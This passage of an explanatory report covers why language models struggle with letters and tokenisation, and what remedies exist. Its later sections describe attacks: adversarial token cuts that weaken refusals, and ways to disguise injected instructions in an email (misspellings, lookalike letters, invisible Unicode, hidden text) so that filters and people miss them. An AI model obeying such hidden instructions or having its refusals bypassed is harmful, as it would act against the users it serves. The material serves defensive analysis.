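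Kaushal and Mahowald tested only whether a token contained a given letter, and reported a score of 93.7 for the open model GPT-J, where chance is about 50. Sato and Sasano later concluded that this figure was for the letter z alone. Their own probe of GPT-J scored 88.0% across all letters, and 84.0% once it could no longer rely on longer tokens containing more letters. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) reports that sufficiently large models can spell out whole words with near-perfect accuracy, which it calls the "spelling miracle".

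Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate probe to identify the letter at each of the first five positions in a token from the token's embedding. They used 90% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this ten times. The probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time from the embeddings of LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, but accuracy fell with each later position. They recovered little from Amber's embeddings, even about the first letter.

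Hiraoka and Inui then probed the output of each layer while the model was spelling. To look for the third letter of "token", for example, they used the model's internal state after it had received "t o". The probes' accuracy fell in the middle layers, then rose sharply, and was almost perfect near the end in the three models that spelled well. In LLaMA3-8B, the sharp rise came a little before the halfway point. In three of the four models, it came at the layer where attention to the token being spelled was highest. They conclude that embeddings don't contain the full spelling and that later layers reconstruct the rest.

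However, this comparison favours the later layers. The embedding probe receives only the token, while the layer probes also benefit from the letters already written, and after "t o k e" the next letter is easy to guess. The internal state in the final layers also largely determines what the model will write next, so we would expect a probe to find the next letter there.

*Character Information in Language Models* also suggests that embeddings contain more than the first letter. In 16 open models, a probe on a word's own tokens identified its last letter more accurately than guessing from the word's length and set of letters. About 73% of this advantage was already present in the embedding, compared with 53–56% for the first letter.

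The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different words. Hiraoka and Inui tested single tokens of at least five letters. The newer study also included words made of several tokens, and the last token may be a common ending that also appeared in other words in the probe's training data. It is therefore still unclear how much of a long token's spelling its embedding contains.

### Why a model can spell a word but not use its letters

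A model can use information about a letter only if it reaches the place where the model forms its answer. *Character Information in Language Models* compares what a probe can read at a word's own tokens, in a sentence with no question, with what it can read just before the answer when the prompt contains a question. The information at the word did not grow reliably with model size. The question added a second signal, which grew with model size, but only in the later layers. For the last letter, about 70% of the question's effect appeared only when the question was about that letter, and not with a different question about the word's letters.

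This is a plausible solution to the puzzle. A model may have learned to retrieve letters for a familiar request, such as spelling a word from beginning to end, but not for another. Hiraoka and Inui likewise describe spelling aloud as a learned task, and don't expect success at it to carry over to reversing words or inserting letters. Even separating the letters may not make a model work letter by letter. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given single characters rebuild representations of whole words and rely on them.

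*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* claims that when models count, they often compute the right number and then suppress it in their last layers. Its probes recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, while the models' own accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, nearly always answered "1", and its final layers made that answer more likely.

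But a word needs to be fairly long to contain the same letter three times, so a probe can partly predict the count from the word's length. *Character Information in Language Models* tested for such shortcuts. In its original counting task, the probe beat a guess based on simple properties of the word in only 2 of 16 models. After a redesign that removed the main shortcuts, it beat that guess in 14. The models therefore contain some information about the count, but the 80% probably overstates how much. Neither study's probes can show that a model uses the information they find.

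### A limit that varies and can change

Sato and Sasano's probe scored 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more. Hou and colleagues found that models' internal states retained the most information about the letters of normal words, less about those of misspelled words, and the least about random letters. A model that spells dictionary words well may therefore be much less reliable with an unfamiliar password or file name.

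Models' knowledge of spelling also varies by language, but script alone doesn't explain the differences. In one multilingual model, Kaushal and Mahowald's probe scored 81.4 for Cyrillic, 81.0 for Latin, 78.6 for Devanagari and 76.4 for Arabic. Although Arabic scored lowest there, the Arabic model AraBERT scored highest in Itzhak and Levy's comparison. Itzhak and Levy suggest that Arabic's many word forms may encourage a model to learn letters, or that AraBERT's shorter tokens make spelling easier.

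Developers can also train embeddings to contain spelling. Itzhak and Levy did this before training a language model, and a new probe could then spell 93.5% of unseen tokens from those embeddings. This did not make the model better at predicting missing words, so developers had little reason to do it. More recently, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reported that building letter information into embeddings improved results on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling. Xu and Ma's worked examples also improved letter counting without a new tokeniser. A spelling failure in one model may therefore disappear in its successor, even if both receive the same tokens.

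## How far do reasoning, code tools and byte-level models remove the limits?

A model can write out a word's letters before it answers, or it can pass the word to a program. Developers can also train the model further on a particular task, add spelling to its embeddings, or replace tokens with bytes. These remedies differ greatly in the resources they need, and some solve one task but leave a closely related one almost as hard as before.

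### Writing the letters out

When "strawberry" follows a space, GPT-4o receives it as a single token, number 101830. If the model is asked how many r's the word contains and answers immediately, it has to get from that token to "3" in one pass through its layers. If it first writes the word with a separator between the letters, each letter becomes a separate token in its input, and it can keep a running count.

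| Letter written | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each step of the count only requires the model to recognise one letter and add 0 or 1 to the running total. But spelling out token 101830 as its ten letters still depends on what the model learned in training. LLaMA3-8B misspelled about one in eighteen of the tokens in Hiraoka and Inui's test, and counting step by step doesn't correct those errors.

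The counting can go wrong too, and working in steps helps only if the model completes every step. *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes GPT-4o counting the e's in the first sentence of the US Declaration of Independence word by word. In giving its first ten counts, it skipped six words and got three of the counts wrong.

The model also has to spell the word out before it answers. In May 2026 a reporter asked Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results, how many r's are in "enigmatic". According to PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*, it replied that there was one, then spelled the word correctly, with no r. The spelling came after the answer, so it could not affect the count.

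Spelling out text is also slow. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a short answer that takes GPT-4o six token predictions and would take 25 if it predicted single letters. The delay is acceptable for one word, but a web page of 2,000 words has around 10,000 letters. An agent will therefore spell out only the strings it has some reason to check, and it may have no reason to check a web address with one wrong letter.

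### Letting a program count

A model that can run code can correctly count how often a letter appears in a word it can't spell. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3. To write this line, the model only has to produce the tokens for "strawberry", which the decoding step turns back into letters. The program then counts the characters directly, so it would be just as exact on a text of a million characters.

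The model still has to call the tool, and it won't if it immediately produces a fluent wrong answer. It also has to pass the right string, which is harder than it sounds. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* lists variants of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation marks, and finds that GPT-4's tokeniser uses 22 different tokens for them. So a word that reached the model after a space may need different tokens when the model writes it after a quotation mark.

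When a model copies a dictionary word into a program, it rarely makes a mistake that matters. With an unfamiliar string, it may leave out a character or replace an odd spelling with the usual one, and the program will then give an exact answer about the wrong string. Developers can avoid this by having the program read the original file or email directly.

The model must also write the correct program. The line above returns 0 for "STRAWBERRY" because a capital R has a different code point from a lowercase r. Such mistakes are easier to find than a miscount inside the model, since anyone can read the program and rerun it.

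Conde and colleagues consider letter counting of no practical interest for language models, because an ordinary program does it far more efficiently. That is right about counting. But an agent's difficulty is often to notice that a string needs checking, and a code tool does nothing until the model calls it. (Access to code also enables an agent to decode a disguised instruction that the model could not read by itself.)

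### Training a model to count

Conde and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could learn to count letters without a tool. They fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a small set of examples of one task. They trained it on 7,790 English words, each with its number of r's, and tested it on another 7,790. They also trained one version to count a's and another to count m's. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

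| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Each version became almost perfect at the letter it had trained on, with the same tokeniser as before. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains and then added them up. (Their own illustration shows how easily this goes wrong. They split "strawberry" into "str", "raw" and "berry", which have four r's between them.)

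However, training on r also cut the errors on m from 917 words to 125. Learning the r's in each token would not help with m, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps how to use knowledge of spelling that it already had. But the same training hardly changed the errors on a, which fell from 1,011 to 983. Training on m didn't help with a either, while training on a roughly halved the errors on both r and m.

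Conde and colleagues do not explain the exception. One possible reason is that the letter a is more often repeated within a word, as in "banana", and *CharBench* found that repeated letters make counting harder. But in that case we would expect the original GPT-4o to be worse at counting a's than r's, and it was slightly better. Conde and colleagues also don't break the errors down by the correct answer. Many English words contain no m, so the model could have improved on m partly by learning to answer "zero" more readily.

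Success on the trained letter did not predict success on the next one, which is a practical problem for developers. The experiment did not cover locating letters, reversing words or copying random strings, and there is little reason to assume the gains would extend to these tasks.

### Adding letters to the embeddings

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, by Markus Rabe, Judith Clymo and Zheren Dong, changes what the model receives. To each token's ordinary embedding, Rabe and colleagues add a second list of numbers, which they compute from the token's letters. For a token t with bytes b₁, b₂ and so on, the two formulas are

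e_chars(t) = (1/α) · [ R(e_b₁, 1) + R(e_b₂, 2) + … + R(e_b₁₆, 16) ]

e_bee(t) = ½ · [ e_tok(t) + e_chars(t) ]

Here e_tok is the ordinary embedding, and e_b is a learned list of numbers for each of the 256 possible bytes. The constant α keeps the two parts at a similar size. R rotates each byte's numbers by an amount that depends on the byte's position in the token. Without R, "tea" and "eat" would have identical letter parts. The method uses only a token's first 16 bytes, which is enough for most English words.

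The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on the same data in the same order, one with the added letters and one without. In the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, the letters raised accuracy at counting from 12.6% to 27.4% and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%, but neither model could reverse any words.

The gains are real, but the scores are low. A model that always answered "one" would probably have beaten both if the questions asked about letters that the words contain, though the paper does not describe how the letters were chosen. The 10.3% for positions is also about what a model would get by always answering "e".

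Some of the difficulty may come from generating the output. The new embeddings help the model read letters, but it still writes by choosing whole tokens. To produce "taehw", it has to find tokens that spell this string, and the method doesn't make that easier.

A further test suggests that letter order contributed little to the model's general ability. Test loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, was 2.912 for the ordinary model, 2.897 for the full method and 2.899 for the method without the rotation that encodes letter order. So most of the benefit for ordinary text came from information about which letters a token contains. The researchers did not report how removing the rotation affected the spelling tasks, where order matters more.

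The method adds almost no computation and improved test loss by as much as about 8% more training compute would, which makes it attractive to a developer about to train a new model. It resembles the letter module that Cosma and colleagues tested, and neither has yet been shown to work in a large commercial model.

### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A byte-level model receives each letter directly, at least in English, so it doesn't have to infer spelling from tokens. *ByT5*, by Xue, Barua and colleagues, describes one of the earlier models of this kind and lists other advantages: such models can process any language, cope better with misspelled or garbled text, and spare developers from building and maintaining a tokeniser.

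A single character can, however, take more than one byte. The German name "München" has seven letters but takes eight bytes in UTF-8, because ü takes two. A Chinese character usually takes three. A byte-level model still has to learn which bytes form a character, although it has far fewer combinations to learn than a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

The main obstacle has been the cost of longer sequences. Newer designs reduce it by grouping the bytes inside the model. *Toward LLMs That Understand Misspellings* reports on one of them, the Byte Latent Transformer by Artidoro Pagnoni, Ram Pasunuru and collaborators at Meta and two universities, which did better than Meta's token-based Llama 3 on spelling and noisy text. It forms its groups according to how hard the next byte is to predict. The measure of difficulty is entropy,

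H = − Σ p(b) · log₂ p(b)

where p(b) is the probability that the next byte is b, and the sum runs over all 256 bytes. If the next byte is certain, H is 0. If eight bytes are equally likely, H is 3. After "strawber" the next letter is almost certain, so it can join the current group. At the start of a new word many letters are possible, and the model begins a new group. A large network then processes the groups, and smaller networks convert between groups and bytes at either end.

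The large network therefore still works on chunks, but a smaller network computes each chunk's representation from its bytes instead of looking it up in a table.

Even so, few developers will give up a good token-based model and pay to train a replacement from scratch. In October 2026, Benjamin Minixhofer and colleagues published a method in *Nature*, called "byteification", that avoids this by converting an existing model into a byte-level one. According to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news release from one of the universities involved, the conversion takes less than 1% of the training such a model typically needs and largely preserves the original's performance. The converted models also outperform all previously published byte-level models of comparable size.

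The layered design makes such a conversion possible. The groups of bytes can be about as long as tokens, so a developer can keep the large network and what it has learned about language and the world, and attach new parts that read and write bytes. Further training then gets the old and new parts to work together. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which took part in the study, calls its converted models Bolmo. VentureBeat's *Bolmo's architecture unlocks efficient byte-level LM training* reports that Ai2 considers it an advantage that users can adjust how strongly the model compresses its input. Longer groups mean fewer steps for the large network, but presumably reduce quality somewhat if they become too long.

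Valentin Hofmann, the study's last author, says in the release that the converted models are "substantively better" at tasks such as spelling a word backwards. The release gives no figures, so their performance could be anywhere from modestly improved to nearly perfect. The phrase "largely preserves" implies that the model loses something in the conversion. The comparison with other byte-level models also does not show how the converted models compare with the strongest token-based systems.

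For a model trained on six trillion tokens, less than 1% of the usual training could still mean up to 60 billion more tokens. The conversion also requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that builds an agent on a commercial model through an online service can't byteify it and has to wait until the provider does.

A model can still answer incorrectly when the letters are visible, as Zhang and colleagues showed with quoted strings, and a byte-level model would have the same problem keeping count. It should have a larger advantage on tasks that mainly require the right letters in the right order, such as copying an unfamiliar string, though the release doesn't mention tests of copying.

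### "Strawberry", "cranberry" and "Google"

Despite these remedies, widely used products were still miscounting letters in 2026. In December 2025, Gülen (2025) reported in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* that ChatGPT still gave the old wrong answer when running OpenAI's newest model at the time. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry".

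Users soon tried "cranberry", which also has three r's. One posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted only one. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…* (2026), GPT-5.5 counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but found only two in "cranberry". When the reporter questioned the second answer, ChatGPT attributed it to a "counting error". This explanation is not evidence about the cause, because a model generates such explanations in the same way as any other text.

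Both TechRadar and 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* suggest that OpenAI may have hard-coded the answer, storing a fixed reply to this question, but neither has direct evidence. Extra training on the famous example could produce the same pattern. Whatever OpenAI changed was probably narrower than the training that Conde and colleagues gave GPT-4o, since their model miscounted the r's in fewer than 1% of the test words. ChatGPT can also run programs for many of its users, and one line of Python would have counted the letters correctly. The wrong answers suggest that the model did not call the tool, or did not have it in those conversations.

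A month later, users found that Google's AI Overviews made similar errors, such as counting two p's in "Google". Financial Express' *Why Google's AI cannot spell 'Google'* lists other cases, including two t's in "Gemini" and two d's in "journalism", even though the answer about "journalism" also spelled the word correctly. Shrivastava's *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* reports the misspellings "journadism" and "Trpum", for Trump. Google told the news site TechCrunch that "counting within words has been a known challenge for LLMs" and that it was working on a fix.

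In most of these examples the user asked about a letter that the word does not contain. "How many p's are in Google?" implies that there are some, and the model may have answered as if that were true. Tokenisation makes this mistake easier, because the model doesn't receive the word as separate letters, but it doesn't explain why the answer was two instead of none. Google's statement doesn't settle this, because it mentions the difficulty but not its cause.

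Screenshots should be treated with particular caution. When odd AI Overviews spread online in 2024, Google (2024) said that a very large number of the screenshots were fake. Google had an interest in saying so, but fakes are easy to make. Reporters' own tests are better evidence. PC Gamer's reporter, using Chrome, got the answer that "Google" contains two p's. That answer later disappeared in Chrome but still appeared in Firefox, so even a genuine result may not recur in another browser or on another day.

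Such reports show that a product on the market gave a wrong answer to an easy question, but not how often it does so, because people post the failures and ignore the correct answers. Suppose a system miscounts letters in only 1% of words. If 300 people each try a different word, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer to post.

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters. Rabe and colleagues' model with spelling information in its embeddings correctly answered "3" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", but it got most of the questions in their counting test wrong.

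*Google AI Overviews Character Counter Tool* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that AI Overviews gained an interactive character counter in September 2026 for people who search for one. A program does the counting for this one task, but Google has not presented the tool as the promised fix.

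## What happens when the same text is cut into different tokens?

A model can receive a word as separate letters without any change to its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary contains every single letter as well as longer tokens such as "berry", so ten one-letter tokens could spell "strawberry" instead of the usual three tokens. The tokeniser never produces the ten-token sequence because it always returns the same sequence for a given text, called the canonical tokenisation. Any other sequence of tokens from the vocabulary that spells the same text is a non-canonical tokenisation.

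When the same text is cut into different tokens, any systematic difference in a model's answers must come from the tokens. Non-canonical tokenisations are therefore a good test of how much a model depends on its tokeniser. They also matter for safety, because developers normally use canonical tokenisations when they train a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Counting the possible cuts

A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between its letters, and a tokenisation either cuts or doesn't cut at each gap. If every chunk were a token, the word would have 2^(n−1) tokenisations. "Cat" would have 2² = 4 (cat, c-at, ca-t and c-a-t), and "strawberry" would have 2⁹ = 512.

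Real vocabularies contain only some of these chunks and so allow fewer cuts. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small vocabulary with the 26 letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The word "revolution" also has ten letters. It can stay whole, or it can be split so that "v" is its own token and "re", "ol" and "ution" are each either one token or separate letters. That makes 1 + 2 × 2 × 2 = 9 tokenisations instead of 512. But the numbers multiply from word to word, so a text of 100 such words would still have 9¹⁰⁰ tokenisations, more than 10⁹⁵.

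A language model assigns a probability to each of these sequences, and the probability of the text is their sum:

p(x) = Σ p(v), over all token sequences v that spell x

The 2024 paper *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* concludes that the canonical sequence is in practice the most likely one and accounts for almost all of a text's total probability. A model therefore seldom writes a non-canonical sequence, although it can produce "T" and then "he" where the tokeniser would use "The". Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens by decoding the output of four models and encoding it again. Re-encoding changed up to 5.2% of the outputs, but never more than 0.08% of all tokens.

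### How much performance survives

Models rarely encounter text cut into anything other than its canonical tokens. Zheng and colleagues tested whether three instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further on examples of requests and replies, could still read such text. They took prompts from 20 benchmarks and cut the canonical tokens either into smaller ones at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

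| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages make the weakest model look better than it is. HellaSwag, for example, asks a model to choose the best of four endings, so guessing would score about 25%. When the text was split into single characters, OLMo fell from 68.0% to 28.2%. It had lost nearly all its ability to do the task, but by this measure it kept 41% of its performance. Qwen fell only from 79.6% to 72.2%, so its high average reflects real tolerance.

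On some tasks, unusual cuts helped. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks on which they expected this and tested Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a program | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add and subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

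The first three tasks used single characters as tokens. For arithmetic, the researchers grouped digits in threes from the right instead of the left, so 1000000 became 1|000|000 rather than 100|000|0. Each group then stands for units, thousands or millions, whatever the length of the number.

The counting result bears on the dispute over whether tokenisation causes miscounting. This experiment changed only the tokens, whereas earlier ones put spaces or commas between the letters, which also changed the text. Giving each letter its own token removed about a fifth of the errors. Tokenisation therefore caused some of the miscounts, but the model still got more than a quarter of the words wrong. Tokenisation's true share of the errors could be larger, because the model had little training on single-letter tokens.

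The canonical cut has also proved not to be the best one in other cases. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, studied phrases that make models produce false or garbled output. Tokenising the same phrases differently reduced such errors by 90% in Llama 3.1. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2 the same programming problems under many random cuts. The model solved some problems only under an unusual cut, although random cuts could also lower its success on easy ones. Developers can therefore vary the cut to obtain varied answers, but the choice of tokens, which should make no difference, can determine whether the model writes a working program.

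### What instruction tuning changes

How well a model handles unusual token splits depends strongly on its training. Zheng and colleagues gave base models, which have not yet had instruction tuning, prompts split into single-character tokens and got garbled text such as "you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". At best, 32% of the words in these replies were common English words. Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning.

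To find out which part of that training mattered, the researchers trained a small Llama model and varied the procedure. With the usual chat format, which marks where the request ends and the reply begins, 79% of the model's words were common English words. Without any such format, 7% were. A simple template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" also worked.

A model may process an unusually tokenised word much as it would a misspelled one. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a clean reply however the request is written.

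Two further tests partly support this. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B could both repeat more than 90% of unusually tokenised words, so the base model can recognise the words but has trouble writing a reply. When the researchers paired a real misspelling with a correctly spelled but unusually tokenised word, both versions were close to chance at choosing the misspelled one (48.2% and 55.8%). The models therefore can't tell the two apart, but this doesn't quite show that they treat both as misspelled, since a model that treated both as normal would score the same.

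Jain and colleagues found a similar parallel between non-canonical tokenisation and misspelling inside OLMo-2. During training, the model's internal states for non-canonical prompts and for prompts with typos both moved closer to those for canonical prompts in every layer they examined except the last, where they moved further away. They also report that success on non-canonically tokenised programming problems rose sharply with instruction tuning. But success on canonical prompts rose too, so part of the increase came from the model getting better at programming.

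### How models rebuild words from letters

A model that receives a word as separate letters still seems to work with the whole word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, by Zhipeng Yang and colleagues, describes how this happens in three instruction-tuned models. The researchers gave the models questions split into single characters and compared the internal state at each character with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. They counted a canonical token of the question as recovered if it was among the five closest matches anywhere in the text.

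The best layer recovered between 51% and 97% of the canonical tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Random cuts gave a similar pattern, so the effect isn't limited to single characters.

Finding a word in the internal states doesn't prove that the model uses it. Yang and colleagues therefore removed it, by changing the internal state h at each of the word's letters to

h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

The list of numbers w represents the word's token at the model's output, and ⟨h, w⟩ measures how strongly h points in the direction of w. If w has length 1, the formula removes exactly that part of h and leaves the rest unchanged. The models answered far fewer questions correctly when the removal started in an early layer, but starting in a late layer had little effect. This is good evidence that the models need the rebuilt words, but weaker evidence that they need them mainly in the early layers, because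 a removal that starts early also continues through all the later ones.

In a second intervention, the researchers stopped the letters of each canonical token from exchanging information through attention. Doing this in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models, and the models answered fewer questions correctly.

But the amount of recovery doesn't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On one set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Yang and colleagues found a clearer relationship within a family of models, where larger models recovered more words in early layers and lost less accuracy.

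### Other languages

All of this evidence comes from English or program code, and tokenisers tend to work best for English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models from three families across six tasks and 27 languages. The table gives the average share of its usual score that each model lost.

| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
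|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.3% under random cuts in Zheng and colleagues' tests, about half as much as here. The two studies used different tasks, so language may not account for the whole difference. But results also varied widely between languages on the same task. Qwen3-8B stayed close to its usual accuracy in English even with very fine cuts, but did much worse in Basque and Hungarian.

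Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into many pieces. Unusual cuts also usually increase the number of tokens, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test with cuts that kept that number within 5% of the original. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the cuts matters, not only their number.

The researchers can't say how much of the difference comes from the tokeniser and how much from the amount of training text in each language, since English has an advantage in both. They also left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of the main comparison because the canonical tokenisation of these languages in Qwen's tokeniser is already close to single characters and could hardly be split further. The 27-language average is therefore weak evidence about the languages that tokenisers handle worst.

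Larger models did somewhat better. On questions about a passage, cutting the text into tokens at random lowered performance by 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

### When someone chooses the cut

Random cuts show how well a model performs on average, but an attacker would look for the worst case. An adversarial tokenisation is a non-canonical tokenisation chosen to make a model behave worse or less safely. Steger and colleagues trained a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words, using only canonically tokenised text. The model then answered 94% of questions correctly with canonical tokenisation, about 64% with random cuts, and 6% with cuts chosen to mislead it.

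Cutting a request into unusual tokens can weaken a model's learned refusals while leaving the request's meaning readable to the model. Steger and colleagues relate this to two stages of training. A model first learns to understand language from an enormous and often messy collection of text, full of typos and odd formatting. It later learns what to refuse from a much smaller and cleaner set of examples. Its understanding may therefore extend to unusual token sequences that its refusals don't cover.

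This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Models learn to reply fluently to unusually tokenised requests during instruction tuning, even though that stage also uses clean, canonical text. So training on canonical text doesn't always make behaviour depend on canonical tokens. Perhaps a fluent reply requires only the gist of a request, while a refusal depends on recognising particular words clearly. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, found no deliberately fragmented requests among 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets, but retraining models on such requests did not reliably repair their refusals without also making them refuse harmless requests.

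Training on varied cuts has worked better for ordinary questions. After Steger and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on many tokenisations of each question, random cuts barely lowered its accuracy. Under adversarial cuts, the best version in their main comparison answered 70% correctly instead of 6%, which still leaves many errors. The questions were about spelling, so the result doesn't show that the method would protect refusals.

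Ghosh and Jyothi also recommend training on varied cuts, but their results are less encouraging. They trained Qwen3-8B on English science questions and tested it in all 27 languages. In their best version, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% under random cuts and from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokens, so the gap did not shrink. Repeating each question thirty times with its canonical tokens gave 73.7% under random cuts and 81.2% with canonical tokens. Most of the improvement therefore came from more training on the task, and the variety of cuts added about one point.

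### Who supplies the tokens?

An attacker can use an adversarial tokenisation only if they can give the model token numbers. Someone who can supply only text can't directly control how the tokeniser splits it. The sender of the plumber's invoice, for example, can write anything in the email, but the agent's own software turns the email into tokens.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can enforce this for everyone who uses the service. If its interface accepts token numbers, it can decode them into text and encode the text again before the model receives it. In symbols, it replaces a sequence v with

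v′ = encode(decode(v))

All tokenisations of a text decode to the same characters, so decoding the input and tokenising it again produces the canonical tokenisation, whatever token sequence an attacker sent. This requires no change to the model and very little computation.

Re-tokenising unusual sequences is better than rejecting them. Models occasionally produce such sequences themselves, and an honest user may send a model's earlier reply back as token IDs. In Dong and Qin's tests, a strict filter would have rejected up to one output in twenty, usually because of only a few tokens.

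However, developers have a reason not to re-tokenise everything. When they train an agent on its own output, they want to reward or discourage the exact tokens the model produced, and encoding the text again can change some of them. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that avoids this by keeping the token numbers of the model's own replies and tokenising only new text, such as the result of a tool call. This also suits security, since text from outside still goes through the normal tokeniser.

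The effect on training is probably small in practice. Ordinary re-tokenisation changes fewer than one token in 1,000. Dong and Qin deliberately split about one token in 25, and this changed a training step a little more than half as much as using a different batch of examples would. When they split a tenth of the tokens throughout training, the model trained on the original tokens did better in 14 of 18 pairs, but the average difference could have been due to chance.

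Re-tokenisation does not protect against altered spelling. A misspelled word is a different text, and its canonical tokenisation often consists of smaller pieces, as "dicionary" does in GPT's tokeniser. Encoding it again returns the same pieces. An attacker who can send only text can therefore still partly influence the tokens by choosing which characters to send, including invisible ones.

Re-tokenisation also can't restrain someone who runs an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. That person controls the software around the model, so they can remove the re-tokenisation step or pass in any token numbers. The developer can try to make the model less sensitive to unusual cuts before releasing it, but the user can undo that with further training.

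## Do disguised and invisible instructions reach an agent?

The sender of the plumber's invoice can create two kinds of mismatch through the choice of characters in the email. The first is text that a person can read but that a filter misses and the model may not understand. Most people can read a request for "bnak statemnets", but a filter that searches for "bank statements" lets it through. The second is text that the model receives but a person can't see. The woman sees an ordinary invoice on her screen, while the agent receives a version with an extra sentence.

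### Kinds of disguise

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) sorts disguises by whether they target a human reader, a filter or the model's learned caution. The table lists the main kinds a defender has to recognise.

| Disguise | Person looking at the screen | Filter searching for exact words | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Can usually read it | Misses it | Can often read it |
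| Lookalike letters | Sees normal text | Misses it | Receives unusual tokens, but can often read them |
| Encoded text | Sees gibberish | Misses it | Can sometimes decode it |
| Invisible code points | Sees nothing | Misses them | Receives them unless software removes them |
| Plain text hidden by page formatting | Sees nothing | Finds it in the page's source | Can read it if it receives the source |

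Instruction-tuned models cope fairly well with misspelled and oddly tokenised words, so altering an instruction's spelling does little to stop a model from understanding it. Much the same is true of lookalike letters in a sentence, though they do more damage in a name or web address.

Invisible code points exist because Unicode also has to describe formatting, such as where letters join. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format code points in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that had no visible effect. Some may still show up in a browser or another editor. The model receives them as tokens like any others. Many have legitimate uses in emoji and in Persian, Arabic and Indian scripts, so their presence alone is poor evidence of an attack.

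*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, separates disguise from tricks that only hide text from people. Those tricks leave the model's input unchanged, so the survey classes them as delivery. Disguise changes the text itself so that an inspection misses what the model can still read.

### From arrival to obedience

A hidden instruction has to pass four stages before an agent acts on it. The text must arrive, which means that the software between the email and the model must not remove it. The model must then notice it, treating the characters as a possible message and not as stray formatting. It must decode the message, and finally it must obey. The chance that all four happen is

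P(action) = P(arrives) · P(notices | arrives) · P(decodes | notices) · P(obeys | decodes)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an instruction always arrives, the model notices it 10% of the time, decodes 10% of those it notices, and obeys every one it decodes. The agent then acts on 1% of the instructions. A tester who sees only that 1% might conclude that the model is good at resisting hidden orders, although it has never resisted one. If the developer adds a tool that makes decoding reliable, the rate rises to 10% without any change in the model's willingness to obey.

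A failure at one stage does not show whether the others would fail. Plain text hidden by page formatting skips the decoding stage, because the model receives it as ordinary English.

### Does the text arrive?

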